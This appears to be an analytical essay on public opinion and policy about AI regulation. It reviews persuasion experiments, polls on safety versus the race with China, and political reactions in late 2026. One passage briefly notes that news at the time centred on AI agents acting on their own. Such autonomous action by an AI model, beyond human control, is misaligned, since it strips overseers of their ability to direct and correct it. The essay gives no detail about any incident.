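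Experiments can measure persuasion directly because researchers randomly assign the messages people see. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation from a fictitious politician. A control group read nothing, and 64% of that group wanted politicians to intervene. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans good or bad news about AI's environmental effects and asked about environmental regulation of AI companies on a scale from −100 to 100.

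| Experiment | Message | Change in support for intervention or regulation | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battiston and colleagues | AI will raise productivity and create jobs | −2.6 percentage points | 0.033 |
| | AI will destroy jobs and worsen working conditions | +6.7 percentage points | below 0.001 |
| | Both are possible | +4.0 percentage points | 0.001 |
| Brodeur and colleagues | AI saves energy | −4.2 points on the scale | 0.069 |
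| | AI uses a great deal of energy | +5.4 points on the scale | 0.027 |

In the first experiment, the pessimistic statement had more than twice the effect of the optimistic one. Even if the whole population read the optimistic statement and reacted as the sample did, about 61% would still want intervention. The second experiment is less conclusive than its abstract suggests. Its *p*-values for regulation come from one-sided tests, which count only changes in the predicted direction, and neither result would reach the 0.05 threshold under the usual two-sided test.

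Opponents of limits may gain more from keeping people passive. In a study by Battiston and colleagues, 45% of the control group were willing to support a real online petition. Reading a statement that wasn't pessimistic lowered willingness by about three percentage points. Only about 3% of the whole sample went on to sign, so many people who want politicians to act may do little to make them.

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a December 2025 survey in which 14,239 people in seven countries chose between pairs of invented regulatory proposals whose features varied at random. Proposals that put safety first beat those that put innovation first by 12 percentage points, or roughly 56% to 44%. The preferences for government over company control and for international over national rules were each only about a quarter as large. In China the preference for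 safety was not statistically significant, and Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules.

This experiment measures people's preferences, but doesn't test whether a speech like JD Vance's could change them. Respondents with high incomes, degrees and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety less strongly than others did. Officials probably talk to such people more often, which could help explain any gap between policy and public opinion.

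There is less evidence on the warning about China. In *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a survey report from January 2019, Americans read one of three arguments about an AI arms race. The argument for staying ahead of China barely changed their views, but a warning that the race could lead to a catastrophic war reduced support for investing in military AI. The questions were about military spending and cooperation with China, not safety rules. Reminders of the rivalry can make people give up a protection, at least in China. Lee, Larsen and Wu found in *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China* that such reminders made internet users there more willing to share their data.

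The main arguments against limiting frontier AI include warnings about China, overregulation and powerful incumbents. No published experiment seems to test whether these warnings make people less willing to support limits.

The evidence that campaigners can persuade people also has gaps. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard discussion of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of those new to the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. The audience had chosen to attend, there was no control group, and Nate Soares co-wrote both the book and the study.

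### What the polls show

Support for AI regulation has risen in the United States, which suggests that opponents have not won over the public. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the share who want more regulation at 66% in October, six points higher than in December 2025, while 12% wanted less. If each poll had about 1,000 respondents, chance alone could account for a change of roughly four points, so the rise is probably real. Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans wanted more regulation.

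Poll questions about stricter AI rules are easy to say yes to when they mention no trade-off. In April 2026, Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter rules and keeping the American lead over China, and most chose the rules, as Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. A March 2025 poll gave a similar result, but most of its respondents also wanted to preserve the lead.

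Other research confirms that Americans care about the race. Only 22% of adults told Pew Research Center (2026) in June that American leadership in AI was not too important or not at all important. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that the public broadly shares the White House's view of AI as a competitive race. Many Americans therefore seem to accept the first premise of the race argument but reject its conclusion.

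Accelerationism has done less well. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, from the Institute for Family Studies, reports that 32% of voters agreed and 31% disagreed with Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is "a moral obligation" when they were shown it without his name.

Politicians, too, were willing to regulate AI at first. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, which combines a survey of state legislators with case studies, found broad support in both parties when AI policy was new. So where opponents have succeeded, it was probably more through access to decision-makers than by changing the public's mind. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the researcher Samm Sacks says it is an "open secret" in Washington that attaching the word China to anything will get it done.

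Officials can ignore a majority more easily when its members care more about other things. In a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, Trippenbach and colleagues found that the public ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment. In October 2026, Americans still told Navigator Research that AI mattered less than inflation and the economy, although more of them wanted Congress and the president to make it a priority.

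### The reaction in late 2026

Public alarm about AI was high in September 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported on 30 September that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. It also found that 86% would require developers to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reported that eight in ten people in a poll from the same month wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control.

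Some of this concern predated the alarm in September, which may have drawn attention to a worry that many people already had. In the Quinnipiac poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. More people worried about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents acting on their own (33%), which was the danger in the news.

Politicians reacted too. That month Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. In November, according to Reason, Casar named a narrower ban on self-improving AI as a priority for the next Congress. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reported that at the UN General Assembly, Secretary-General António Guterres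 asked for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks, and Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, warned against technology without rules.

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in an appeal his office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He plans to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks. Less than two years before the appeal, Britain had dropped the word "safety" from the name of its AI institute.

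Gold (2026), in the opinion piece *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, argued that the administration and its allies were alone in wanting AI to accelerate without ground rules, and that even Xi Jinping sounded more cautious than Trump. Although 35 governments had signed the administration's statement on AI opportunity in June, many of them also want safety rules, so signing it doesn't show that she is wrong. Isolation harms the United States less than it would harm most countries, because a limit on frontier AI would achieve little without US participation.

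Opponents of regulation seem mostly to have failed to contain an alarm that other events caused. The attack on Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic both came before Trump's speech at the UN, and neither was a response to those opponents. The industry's election spending did anger some voters, which is the best evidence for a backlash against resistance itself.

### Statements and binding rules

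By early December 2026 the reaction had changed what people said much more than what developers had to do.

| Where | New statement or proposal since September | New binding limit on frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| US Congress | A superintelligence ban and several bills that would let officials block unsafe models | None |
| White House | An accord under which six companies will hire outside auditors | None |
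| Britain | A proposed compact on human control | None |
| United Nations | A declaration by 22 countries and an appeal from the Secretary-General | None |

Three months is a short time to pass a law, so the last column doesn't show that the reaction failed. But Britain isn't hurrying to legislate. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wanted international principles before a British bill, so British rules may have to wait for other governments.

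Existing binding rules have mostly survived. The EU began enforcing its duties on general-purpose models in August 2026, on the timetable it had set two years earlier, and California's law remains in force despite the federal campaign against state rules. The main exception is President Biden's 2023 executive order, which had required developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government. Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. This was a defeat in the strict sense, and its immediate cause was Trump's campaign promise to repeal the order. It is unclear how much the technology investors who backed him influenced that promise.
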